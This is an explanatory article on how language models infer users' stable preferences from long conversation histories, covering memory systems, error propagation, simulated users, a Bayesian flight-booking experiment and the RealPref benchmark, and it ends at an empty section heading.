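# How well language models infer a user's stable preferences from long conversations, and what happens to early mistakes

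## What it means to infer a stable preference from conversation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from a large amount of text to write replies in ordinary language. On its own, a model retains nothing once a conversation ends. The companies that make these assistants have therefore added ways to carry information forward, so that users don't have to repeat details such as their job, an allergy or a dislike of long answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in April 2024 with a list of saved notes, which the assistant wrote mostly when a user told it to remember something. A year later, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process began compiling notes from past chats without users having to ask.

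A user profile is the set of statements about a user, including facts, traits and preferences, that a model holds or could produce on request. The idea is much older than chatbots. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) described Grundy, a program that used stereotypes to build a model of each user from a small amount of information, and discussed how to resolve conflicts between the program's uncertain guesses. *User Models for Information Systems* (Borgman and Plute) classified such models as static or dynamic, stated or inferred, and short-term or long-term. Researchers still draw all three distinctions.

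Ruth, a hypothetical user, tells an assistant that a friend is coming to dinner and asks for a quick vegetarian recipe for her guest. The assistant gives her a chickpea curry recipe and saves the note "User is vegetarian" for later, which is wrong because Ruth eats meat.

### Facts, passing needs and preferences

Ruth's message contains a stated fact (a friend is coming to dinner) and a passing need (something meatless and fast, by this evening). A stable preference is a liking, or a way of wanting things done, that holds across topics and over weeks or months. If Ruth spends the spring asking the assistant to shorten a travel plan, then a letter to her landlord, then an explanation of her pension, the assistant can reasonably conclude that she prefers short answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) uses a slightly wider category, the user attribute,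 which must be "stable, long-term, and context-independent". It includes lasting facts, such as being a Java developer, as well as preferences.

Preferences also change, often without the user saying so. Suppose Ruth says in March that she loves recipes that take all afternoon, then mentions in June that she has started working nights. By July she may want dinner in twenty minutes, which would make her March remark out of date even though she never took it back. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests for this gap between stated and current preferences, using repeated surveys of 160 people to set how often its simulated preferences change. A belief update is a change in an inference about the user in response to relevant new evidence. In Ruth's case, that evidence is her new job, which she mentions without saying anything about food.

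Designers of memory systems try to write these distinctions into their instructions. The prompt in *HERO* (2026), a memory framework, sorts notes into one-time facts ("User visited Tokyo"), situational states ("User is currently injured") and stable traits or habits. The stricter checklist in *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), excludes passing moods, one-off requests for help such as Ruth's recipe, wishes that apply only to a text the user wants translated or rewritten, and apparent preferences that merely reflect the language or culture of the conversation.

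In their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a preference explicit when the user states it directly and implicit when the system has to infer it from behaviour or context. Explicit statements are informative but scarce, so systems rely heavily on inference. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) divide implicit preferences further. If Ruth really were vegetarian, she might reveal it incidentally, in an email to a restaurant that she wants the assistant to polish. Or she might never mention it, and only ask in separate chats whether Parmesan contains rennet, how much protein lentils have, and what she could order at a steakhouse.

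However, a request for a vegetarian recipe looks much like evidence of this last sort. The assistant that labels Ruth a vegetarian does what it should do for a real vegetarian, but it has too little evidence. Asserting something about a user that the available evidence does not support is called over-inference. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system that concludes from one translation request that the user "is learning French".

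In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set explicit thresholds for how much evidence is enough to infer a preference from social-media activity. Their procedure first generates up to three possible readings of each action, because one click rarely reveals what a person likes. It then searches the user's history for support, adding one point for each explicit action that agrees with a reading and half a point for each implicit one. A long-term preference enters the profile only at 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term intent, such as interest in a coming trip, needs only 3. Contradictory evidence weakens a claim. They chose these thresholds by trial for their own data, in which a user averages more than 4,000 recorded events in 30 days. People give an assistant far less evidence about any one topic, so a system that waited for the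 hundred implicit hints needed to reach 50 points would learn almost nothing about a user. Conversational memory therefore has to use lower thresholds and accept more mistakes.

### Three ways of using a long history

Some months later Ruth asks what she should cook on Sunday. The simplest way to use her history is to put all of it into the model's context window, the text that the model can take in at once. The largest windows among the models Feng and colleagues tested hold a million tokens, or word fragments. The model then receives Ruth's whole history, including the word "guest", although it may still overlook a relevant line among so many others.

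Retrieval means selecting a few passages from the history and giving the model only those. The selection may depend on shared words or on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude's search of past chats is a form of retrieval. A search prompted by Ruth's question might return the curry recipe without the sentence about her friend. It might also miss a later chat in which she asked about roast chicken.

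With stored memory, the system writes notes about the user during or after conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. Claude saves notes by topic as the chat goes on, and ChatGPT's newer memory keeps revising a broader summary. Because notes are short, using them takes little compute even over years of conversation, but they separate a conclusion from the evidence for it. A model given the note "User is vegetarian" on Sunday isn't given the details about the friend, the Thursday or the curry, unless the product also searches old chats, as several now do.

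According to Anthropic, deleting a conversation does not delete the memory entries that came from it, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* gives a similar warning about saved memories. Users of both products can view and correct what the system remembers, though OpenAI's summary page may omit some of what the model can use. To correct a mistake, Ruth would have to suspect it and go looking for it.

### Where errors enter, and how they travel

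A system can make an error when it infers something from a conversation, when it stores or revises what it inferred, when it selects stored information for a new question, or when it uses that information in an answer. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) divides the process in nearly the same way, into extraction, updating, retrieval and question answering.

Ruth's note is an error of inference. One of the examples in *HaluMem* shows an error of storage: a user reports that their health has worsened to "Poor", but the memory still records the earlier improvement to "Good". Selection fails when it leaves out a note relevant to the question or includes an irrelevant one.

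A model may ignore a relevant note about a user or apply a note where it is irrelevant. Feng and colleagues introduce their study with an example of the first failure, in which an assistant has recorded a peanut allergy but still recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives an example of the second, in which a user who likes a lively home full of people asks about a moody cat. When the model is given the stored preference, it becomes much more likely to use words such as "reunion" and "atmosphere" in its reply.

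Ruth's note passes through all four steps. The conversation mentioned the guest but the note did not, so the error occurred at the first step. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this test by tracing an error to the earliest step whose input states a needed fact and whose output does not. No later step has to fail for the error to affect the answer. The storing step keeps the note and a week later merges it with another into "User is vegetarian and likes quick meals." In May Ruth asks how long cooked lentils keep, and the system, which can see the merged note, treats her question as further evidence for it. On Sunday the selecting step correctly picks out the note, because diet is relevant to a question about dinner. The model applies the note and suggests a mushroom risotto.

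Error propagation occurs when a wrong inference about a user is carried into later inferences, stored memory or answers. The mistake is hard to detect from an answer alone, because the answer will agree with the stored note it was based on. Finding the mistake requires comparing the note with the original conversation, which the system may no longer consult.

Later evidence could still correct it. If Ruth asks in June how to roast a chicken, the system has some reason to reconsider, although the chicken might be for another guest. One measure of whether systems reconsider is the revision rate, the share of stored statements about a user that are removed or changed from one session to the next. If a system holds forty statements about Ruth and alters two, the rate is 5 per cent. A low rate can mean either that the profile is accurate or that its mistakes are not being corrected.

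### Simulated users

To find out how often systems make Ruth's kind of mistake, a researcher needs to know what Ruth really likes. Her conversations alone can't establish this because, as Li and colleagues point out, the same history can fit several different sequences of underlying preferences. Asking her would help, but only for what she can report about herself on that day. Privacy is another obstacle, and Duan, Huang and Wei (2026) note in *LifeSim* that public records of people's interactions with assistants over several years are extremely scarce.

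Most studies therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with an assigned profile. For example, a researcher writes a profile saying that Ruth eats everything and likes quick recipes, then has one model play Ruth and another play the assistant. If the assistant infers "User is vegetarian", the researcher knows this is wrong because the profile defines Ruth's preferences. Simulation also produces months' worth of conversation in hours, and it lets the researcher rerun the conversations with one detail changed, such as leaving out the guest.

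The objection to simulated users is that they are too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people do customer-service tasks from a standard test in which language models usually play the user. The 31 simulators they compared were more cooperative and more uniform than the people, supplied their information up front, and showed little real uncertainty. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. When the assistant got something wrong, people pushed back but simulators tended to change course quietly, which bears directly on early mistakes. A simulated Ruth might accept the risotto and move on, and the system would then miss the best evidence it could get of its mistake, a complaint such as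 "why do you keep giving me vegetarian food".

The choice of simulator also mattered in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), where an assistant's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Both studies concern short errands, and the people in the first were acting from written instructions, so the figures do not transfer directly to months of conversation about one's own life. They are still reason not to assume that scores from simulated users would hold for real ones. Zhang and colleagues also found profile extraction harder in real people's chats.

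### Scoring the result

In a multiple-choice test, the model reads the history and picks among prepared replies. *HorizonBench* offers five, written to differ only in the preference they suit, so answers can be marked exactly. One weakness of this format is that a model may find the right option without the history, because it is what most people would like. Li and colleagues guard against this by keeping only questions that five models get wrong when they cannot see the full conversations. Another weakness is that the options help the model. A model that picks "eats everything" from a list might still have written "vegetarian" in its own notes.

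Comparing those notes with the user's true profile tests them directly. Profile recovery is how closely the profile a model infers matches the true one, and researchers can measure it only when the user is simulated. It depends on what the true profile includes. If the system has also noted that Ruth is anxious about hosting, but her assigned profile doesn't mention this, researchers can't check that note against it. A good match also doesn't show that the model will use what it has recorded, so Feng and colleagues test each preference twice, once with a direct question such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" and once with a task, such as planning a spring picnic, in which the allergy should matter.

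The remaining method is to judge the final answer, usually with a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Judges are cheap and fast, and they can assess free text that fixed rules can't score. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80 per cent of the time. It also lists known faults: the order of two answers can sway judges, they favour their own text, and a judge that gives the same verdict every time may still disagree with people.

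*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that its judge matched the majority of human annotators in 90 per cent of comparisons. The annotators were nine graduate students who decided which of two answers better suited someone else's profile. Their agreement with the judge shows that it interprets a profile much as an outsider would, but not that it can tell whether the person profiled would be pleased with the answer.

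A judge's verdict also depends on the profile it receives. If it were given the stored note instead of Ruth's actual preferences, it would give the mushroom risotto full marks. Even when the verdict is correct, we can't tell from it why the system gave its answer, which is why Chen and colleagues object to tests that score only the end result. If the assistant had suggested a quick lentil soup, Ruth might well have liked it, and the score would be the same whether the system had understood her, mistaken her for a vegetarian or remembered nothing about her.

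## A flight-booking test of how models learn from a user's choices

To distinguish learning from luck, researchers need a task for which they can calculate what a perfect learner would conclude from the same evidence. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) uses flight booking as such a task. In each of five rounds, a simulated user and an assistant see the same three new flights, each with a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one, and the user then reveals which flight was the right answer. After each round, the researchers gave the assistant 100 further sets of three flights, without feedback, and counted how often it picked the flight the user would have picked, which random guessing would do 33 per cent of the time.

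Each simulated user in this experiment is a short formula rather than a language model playing a part. The formula has four weights, one per feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and a weight of 1 on duration means a strong preference for long ones. Five possible weights on four features make 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who is indifferent to everything. The formula multiplies each feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, by its weight and adds up the results, and the user takes the flight with the highest total. For example, suppose a user has weights of −1 on price, −0.5 on duration and 0 on the other two features. A flight with a price of 0.1 and a duration of 0.8 scores −0.5, so the user prefers it to a flight with a price of 0.6 and a duration of 0.2, which scores −0.7.

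### The ideal learner

The assistant never sees the weights. The best it can do is what Qiu and colleagues' ideal learner does, which is to keep a probability for every one of the 624 possible sets of preferences instead of betting on one. The probabilities start out equal. After each choice the learner revises them all by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | c, O) = p(c | θ, O) × p(θ) / p(c | O)

Here θ (theta) is one possible set of preferences, O is the three flights on offer, c is the flight the user chose, and the vertical bar means "given". The prior, p(θ), is the probability of those preferences before the choice. The likelihood, p(c | θ, O), is the probability that a user with those preferences would choose that flight. The overall probability of the choice, p(c | O), is the sum of likelihood times prior over all 624 possible sets of preferences. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.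 The result on the left, the posterior, becomes the prior for the next round.

In the flight task, the likelihood is 1 if a set of preferences would have led to the user's choice and 0 if it would not. Each choice therefore rules out every set that conflicts with it. To make a recommendation, the learner averages the weights from all the sets, counting each set in proportion to its probability, and scores the new flights with that average.

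This works because the simulated users always choose according to their preferences. If someone who wants cheap flights once booked an expensive one, the formula would assign their true preference a probability of zero, and no later evidence could raise it because each update multiplies the previous probability. A learner for real people needs a likelihood that allows exceptions. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a study of using language models to supply the starting probabilities for a new user, uses a standard model of choice that gives every option some chance of being chosen.

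An invented example shows how such a learner handles a misleading first choice. Suppose Ruth usually cares most about price, and the assistant considers only two possibilities, that she cares most about price or that she cares most about time. Her first booking is fast and expensive because her sister is in hospital. Suppose a person who cares most about price would book such a flight 20 per cent of the time, and a person who cares most about time would book it 80 per cent of the time. The booking is then 4:1 evidence for time, the wrong answer. Her next three bookings are slow and cheap, and each is 4:1 evidence for price.

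| Ruth's booking | Evidence (price : time) | Odds afterwards | Belief that she cares most about price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | none | 1:1 | 0.5 |
| Fast and expensive | 1:4 | 1:4 | 0.2 |
| Slow and cheap | 4:1 | 1:1 | 0.5 |
| Slow and cheap | 4:1 | 4:1 | 0.8 |
| Slow and cheap | 4:1 | 16:1 | 0.94 |

An assistant that stopped learning after round one would stay at 0.2 and keep offering her expensive flights. The ideal learner recovers, but the misleading booking delays it by two rounds, since two cheap bookings alone would have raised its belief to 0.94. The order of the bookings doesn't affect its final belief. If the hospital visit had come fourth, its belief would have risen to 0.8, 0.94 and 0.98, then fallen back to 0.94.

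### How the models did

Qiu and colleagues tested eight language models and also recruited 720 people online to play the assistant. The number in an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Assistant | Correct after round 1 (%) | Correct after round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
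| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Ideal learner | 58 | 81 |

Gemma 2 9B barely beat guessing after one round, and seeing the correct answers for four more rounds did not improve its accuracy. The paper finds that accuracy often levels off after a single interaction, but this fits the small models much better than the large ones. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, more than the people did, though its final accuracy only matched what the ideal learner had reached after one round.

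The human scores are only a rough comparison, because participants dealt with just 48 of the 624 users and were scored on the five rounds themselves, without the 100 extra sets. Participants also seem to have relied on shortcuts. Many chose the cheapest flight for a simulated user who wanted early departures and didn't care about price. Untrained language models often assume that users want the cheapest flight too, according to *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026).

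The researchers then tried to raise Gemma 2 9B's score without retraining it. Asking the model to think step by step brought the score to 39 per cent. Giving it the flights as bare numbers, in case the wording was the obstacle, left the score at 36 per cent. Extending the conversation from five rounds to thirty left the score at 37 per cent, so the model wasn't just learning slowly.

In another check, the simulated user asked Gemma directly, "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?", and likewise for the other features. When the researchers fed the answers into the ideal learner's method of choosing flights, accuracy rose to 48 per cent, so Gemma had picked up more than its recommendations showed. In a second check, they gave Gemma the ideal learner's conclusions about the user, expressed in words. Its recommendations were still right only 38 per cent of the time. The 37 per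 cent in the table therefore doesn't measure only how well Gemma infers preferences, because Gemma scored about the same when it was given the conclusions.

Some evidence suggests that early assumptions persist. Gemma did worse with users whose preferences were further from its initial assumptions. In one case that Qiu and colleagues plot round by round, it kept assigning high probability to preferences that the user's choices had already ruled out. The ideal learner also began badly in that case, but its estimates moved toward the user's actual preferences.

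### Training on an ideal learner's guesses

Retraining worked much better. Qiu and colleagues generated 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each simulated user, and used them to train two versions of each of three small models. One version learned to imitate an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and the other learned to imitate the ideal learner, including its frequent mistakes in the early rounds. The version trained on the ideal learner's guesses scored higher for all three models. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B reached 76 per cent when trained on those guesses and 61 per cent when trained on the correct answers. Llama 3 8B reached 75 and 62, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 68 and 53.

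The ideal learner's guesses teach a model more than correct answers do, even though some of the guesses are wrong, because each guess is the best conclusion from what the assistant has seen so far. In round one, nothing in the conversation justifies the correct answer, so a model trained to produce it learns to pick flights for no visible reason. Random mistakes don't have the same benefit. When the researchers trained Gemma on correct answers but replaced 40 per cent of them with arbitrary wrong ones, it reached only 45 per cent.

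The training conversations covered all 624 sets of preferences that appear in the test, though with different flights, so the flight scores alone don't prove that the models learned a general skill. Results on other tasks are better evidence. Without any training on hotels, the Gemma trained on guesses chose the right hotel 66 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the version trained on answers and 37 per cent for the original. On a shopping task with real product descriptions, the same three models scored 73, 61 and 54 per cent.

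Qiu and colleagues also had 500 people act as users. Each person first rated their own preferences and then chose a flight from each of five sets of three. Their choices matched their ratings only 60 per cent of the time, which limits how accurately anyone could predict them. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the start, because most people want cheap flights and a model can guess that without learning anything about the individual. Only the trained models improved with more rounds. An assistant that relies on common preferences will be right about most people but will stay wrong about the rest, who have the most to gain from an accurate profile.

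The models trained on the ideal learner's guesses outperformed it with human users. They also outperformed it with simulated users when the researchers made between 10 and 60 per cent of those users' choices inconsistent with their preferences. Part of the reason is probably the all-or-nothing likelihood, which makes the learner ideal only for users who always choose according to their preferences.

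### Looking inside the trained models

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues tested the same models, mainly Gemma 2 9B, to find out whether the trained versions hold something like the ideal learner's probabilities. They measured how often each version agreed with the ideal learner's recommendation, which isn't the same as being right about the user. The version trained on guesses agreed 84 per cent of the time, the version trained on correct answers agreed 69 per cent of the time, and the original stayed close to chance.

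Shuffling the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained version, as Bayes' rule requires. For a user like Ruth, this means a misleading first booking should count no more than a misleading third one. Agreement with the ideal learner held up when one of the user's choices was random, but fell significantly when three were. Agreement is a lenient measure here, because the random choices also misled the ideal learner, whose accuracy about the user dropped from 81 per cent to 68 with one random choice and to 42 with three.

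The trained models were also overconfident. On average, they gave the flight they recommended a probability of 0.74 (trained on guesses) or 0.72 (trained on answers), compared with the 0.46 the ideal learner gave its choice.

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs using probes, simple statistical models that estimate a particular quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes could approximately recover the ideal learner's probabilities from both trained versions, starting around the middle of the network's 42 layers. They were more accurate on the version trained on guesses, and recovered almost nothing from the original Gemma.

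A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also intervened. They overwrote part of the model's internal activity with a pattern typical of, for example, a strong preference for cheap flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the ideal learner's would have and stayed the same when it wouldn't. It did so 77 per cent of the time for the version trained on guesses, but only 52 per cent of the time, close to chance, for the version trained on answers. The version trained on answers seems to contain more information about the user than it uses. When the researchers decoded its beliefs and calculated the recommendations from them directly, agreement with the ideal learner rose from 69 to 78 per cent. The same procedure added only two percentage points for the version trained on guesses.

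In an exploratory experiment, the researchers restricted which parts of the conversation the model could draw on at each step. Agreement fell from 84 to 56 per cent when the model had to carry a belief forward from round to round, but only to 68 per cent when it could gather the evidence from all the rounds at once. An assistant that revises a stored note after each conversation, without going back to the original conversations, resembles the first case. The comparison is loose, since a written note is very different from a pattern of activity inside a network, but it suggests that keeping the evidence has advantages over keeping only the latest conclusion.

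### Newer models

All the models in these experiments are old as of December 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the flight task on the current leading models. The closest evidence comes from other tasks, and it suggests that models have improved but have not solved the problem.

The failure of step-by-step prompting on Gemma 2 probably doesn't generalize to contemporary models. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar and Torre, 2026) compared people with a broad set of these models on a task that separates collecting evidence from drawing conclusions. Extended reasoning greatly improved how well the models drew conclusions, but only modestly improved how well they collected evidence.

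The gap between inferring a user's preferences and using them seems harder to close, although the best test of it also relies on older models. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 a series of 50 film ratings from a user belonging to one of four types. They removed the film titles so that the models couldn't use what they knew about the films. The larger models were better at working out the user's type, but not reliably better at predicting how that user would rate another film. Qiu and colleagues found much the same split in Gemma.

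*JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests 54 models of late 2026 on implicit preferences, using material based on the daily records of 15 real users. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.2 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.0, while the smallest GPT models scored about 51. Newer versions usually did better, but Claude Opus fell from 64.5 per cent in version 4.5 to 59.9 in version 4.8, before reaching 69.5 in version 5.5. These scores can't be compared with the flight results, because the task is different and has no ideal learner to show how much of the remaining error was avoidable. They do show that inferring unstated preferences is still hard for the best models.

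### From numbered options to conversation

The flight task makes inference about as easy as it can be. Every round gives the assistant relevant evidence and ends with the correct answer. The assistant also sees which two flights the user rejected, and these provide much of the information. When Ruth asks for a vegetarian recipe, the assistant doesn't see which dishes she decided against.

The instructions also tell the assistant that the user's preferences will stay the same and forbid it to answer that it needs more information, which removes some of the decisions that cause trouble in practice. Because the assistant has to guess every time, the experiment can't detect over-inference, which is inferring a preference when it should record nothing. Five rounds also can't show whether a stored profile improves over months, or whether an assistant will drop its own early assumption in ordinary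 dialogue.

Outside the laboratory, there is no ideal learner to compare models against. Qiu and colleagues could not build one for their shopping task, because nobody can list everything a shopper might want, and conversation is far more open than shopping. Researchers can still estimate how fast a good learner could learn under more realistic conditions. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used more than 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers, to estimate how much tastes differ over things like length, tables and accuracy. They then simulated a Bayesian learner that learned from one user's votes. After 40 votes, it had closed 58 per cent of the gap between choosing answers by the question alone and choosing them with full knowledge of the user's tastes. Few people would give an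 assistant 40 explicit comparisons about the style of its answers, and the follow-up questions and changes of subject it gets instead are usually harder to interpret.

Conversation has an advantage over the flight task because the assistant can ask questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the flight task so that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could question the user before recommending anything. Its method estimates how much the user's answer would improve the recommendation on average, subtracts a penalty for the user's time, and asks only if the result is positive. Across flights and three other tasks, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. Asking Ruth after her first booking whether she usually cares more about price or time could have let the assistant learn her preference three rounds sooner.

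## RealPref: preferences scattered through long conversation histories

The flight task supplied new evidence in every round, but in ordinary use a person may reveal a preference in only a remark or two, then talk about other things for weeks. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark that measures how much the intervening conversation matters and how much harder the task becomes when the user only hints at a preference. Once formed, the preferences in RealPref stay the same, unlike those in HorizonBench.

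### Earlier tests

PrefEval (2025) established that models often fail to follow preferences revealed earlier in a conversation. In each item, a simulated user reveals a preference, talks about something else, and then makes a request that an assistant unaware of the preference would probably get wrong. With only ten turns in between, about 3,000 tokens, most models followed the preference less than 10 per cent of the time without extra prompting. Even PrefEval's implicit cues are fairly plain. Guo and colleagues quote one user who wants a "gluten-free snack due to my severe intolerance".

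PersonaMem (2025) replaced isolated preferences with 20 full simulated personas and more than 180 histories of up to 60 sessions each, though the users mostly state what they like. CUPID (2025) added preferences that depend on context. Ruth might want curt emails to her landlord and chatty ones to her sister, so an assistant has to work out which earlier conversations are relevant to a new request. None of the ten models tested on CUPID reached 50 per cent precision (the share of what a model inferred that was right) or 65 per cent recall (the share of the true preference that it recovered).

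*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) hid users' preferences inside everyday tasks such as polishing an email. GPT-5-Chat chose the right one of four replies 45.6 per cent of the time. Across all the models tested, accuracy was 49 per cent for preferences that fit a stereotype of the user, 42 per cent for neutral ones and 33 per cent for ones that went against the stereotype. Accuracy was lowest, at 17.5 per cent, when a model had to tell someone else's preference from the user's own. That is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, although the figure varied a lot between models.

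Nobody appears to have published scores on PrefEval or the original PersonaMem for the leading models of late 2026. The recent scores come from small open models and depend heavily on the set-up. In *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-4B scored 61.9 per cent on a set of PrefEval's implicit questions, and 78.8 per cent after they trained it to keep a profile and revise it turn by turn. In *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B the full history, and it scored 30.8 per cent on PrefEval's implicit questions. On PersonaMem it scored 34.4 per cent with 32,000 tokens of history and 25.1 per cent with 128,000. A trained memory system raised its average across the two benchmarks from 30.5 to 72.3 per cent.

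Jiang and colleagues found that much stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, still solved only a limited portion of the tasks in PersonaMem-v3. Those tasks include ranking social-media posts and acting without being asked, so the result doesn't show how these models would do on the two older tests.

### One RealPref item in full

GPT-4.1 wrote nearly all of RealPref, including both sides of the conversations, and the researchers filtered the results. A model under test therefore reads a finished history and never talks to the user. Each of the 100 simulated users has ten preferences that appear in the history and three more that a reader could work out from those ten, for 1,300 in total.

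One user, a makeup artist, avoids routine gym workouts because they bore her, and prefers spontaneous activities such as dancing at community events. The benchmark has four versions of the way she reveals this preference.

| Way of expressing the preference | What the user says |
|---|---|
| Direct statement | She avoids gym workouts, which are "monotonous and uninspiring", and much prefers dancing. |
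| Contextualized mention | She asks for cheap weekend activities, and a turn later mentions the same preference in passing. |
| Stylistic expression | She has "never understood how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every single day". |
| Experience feedback | In one conversation she wants to start a fitness routine but admits to zoning out on the treadmill. In a later one she reports that dancing in a flash mob was more fun than any gym session. |

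The rest of the history is unrelated conversation, such as a request for help with a Windows 10 computer that won't connect to Wi-Fi. In one configuration, 105,000 tokens of it come after her last personal conversation. Finally, she asks what she could do to stay active in her free time.

In the multiple-choice format, the right answer is to join local dance events whenever she feels like it. The wrong answers are group fitness classes at a gym several nights a week, a structured daily programme at home, and a weightlifting schedule. In the true-or-false format, the assistant is given her request with one of these options and judges whether it would suit her. In the open format, the assistant writes its own reply.

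The item has two weaknesses. In the first of the two experience-feedback conversations, the user says that maybe she should try group classes, which gives some support for picking the gym classes. In the stylistic version, the assistant's reply in the history already contrasts dancing with "mechanical" gym routines, which gives the model part of the conclusion it is meant to infer.

### How much the question format matters

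All three wrong options in the gym item are routines, so the right one stands out even to a reader who knows nothing about the user. To measure how much this helps, Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the questions without any history. It got 56.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, more than double the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On true-or-false questions it got 54.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A multiple-choice score of 60 per cent on this benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that a model had learned anything about the user.

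With the history of about 37,000 tokens restored and the preference expressed through experience feedback, GPT-5 mini correctly answered 81.5 per cent of a sample of true-or-false questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9 per cent. The models ranked similarly on open questions, but the gap between the two GPT-5 models and the rest was much wider, probably because nothing in an open question prompts the model to check the user's tastes.

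Claude Sonnet 4 rated the open answers from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 with human ratings of 100 answers. The awareness scale gives the lowest mark to any reply that doesn't mention the preference, so an assistant that suggested a salsa night without saying why would score 1, even if the user liked the suggestion. PersonaMem-v3 does nearly the opposite, failing a reply on one of its checks if it announces the personalization too openly, as in "I know you like X".

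### Indirectness and distance

Open answers generally got worse as users expressed their preferences less directly and the history grew longer, but not for every model. In the table, "yes" means that a model's ratings fell significantly on all three scales.

| Model | Direct statement to experience feedback | 2,000 to 37,000 tokens | 37,000 to 72,000 | 72,000 to 142,000 | Same length, cue further back |
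|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Qwen3-235B | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The models at the bottom of the table rarely used the user's preferences in open answers to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall, which doesn't make them more robust. The last column compares two histories of 142,000 tokens, one with the unrelated conversation spread between the personal sessions and the other with most of it at the end. Both GPT-5 models did worse when most of it came at the end, which suggests that the distance between a cue and the question matters separately from the total length.

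Scattered cues are a particular problem for retrieval. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B the five earlier turns most similar to each question, on top of the full history. Its awareness rating was 4.45 for direct statements but 3.70 for experience feedback. When they replaced those turns with notes from Mem0, a stored-memory system, the ratings were 4.48 and 4.29. A remark about a flash mob isn't very similar to a question about staying active, but a note that combines it with the earlier treadmill remark is. The comparison was small, and GPT-5 mini wrote the notes, so a more capable model had already done some of the inference.

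Unlike RealPref, PersonaMem-v2 found no significant improvement when it cut the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that reasoning limits performance more than length does. The two results are compatible if the kind of filler matters. The extra 96,000 tokens in PersonaMem-v2 were mathematics and code debugging, which a model can easily ignore, and the remaining 32,000 were still dense with personal detail. RealPref's filler is a more general mixture of requests and small talk, and its shortest history is only 2,000 tokens.

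### Applying a preference to a new kind of request

RealPref's other 300 preferences never appear in the history. For example, one user likes street food, quirky guesthouses and unconventional makeup, and an assistant must infer from this that she prefers independent films to formulaic blockbusters. All the models did worse on these unexpressed preferences than on expressed ones. When a sentence was added telling the model to recall the user's preferences, the weaker models scored higher on unexpressed preferences than they had on expressed ones without it. The two GPT-5 models also improved, but still scored lower than they had on expressed preferences without the added sentence.

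These scores should be interpreted carefully because the film preference is itself a guess. GPT-4.1 inferred it from the other preferences, and the researchers checked only that the inference was reasonable. Many people who like unusual hotels also like blockbusters. An assistant that added "dislikes mainstream films" to a real user's profile on this evidence would be over-inferring, but RealPref gives the same conclusion a high score.

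### When the assistant acts or asks questions

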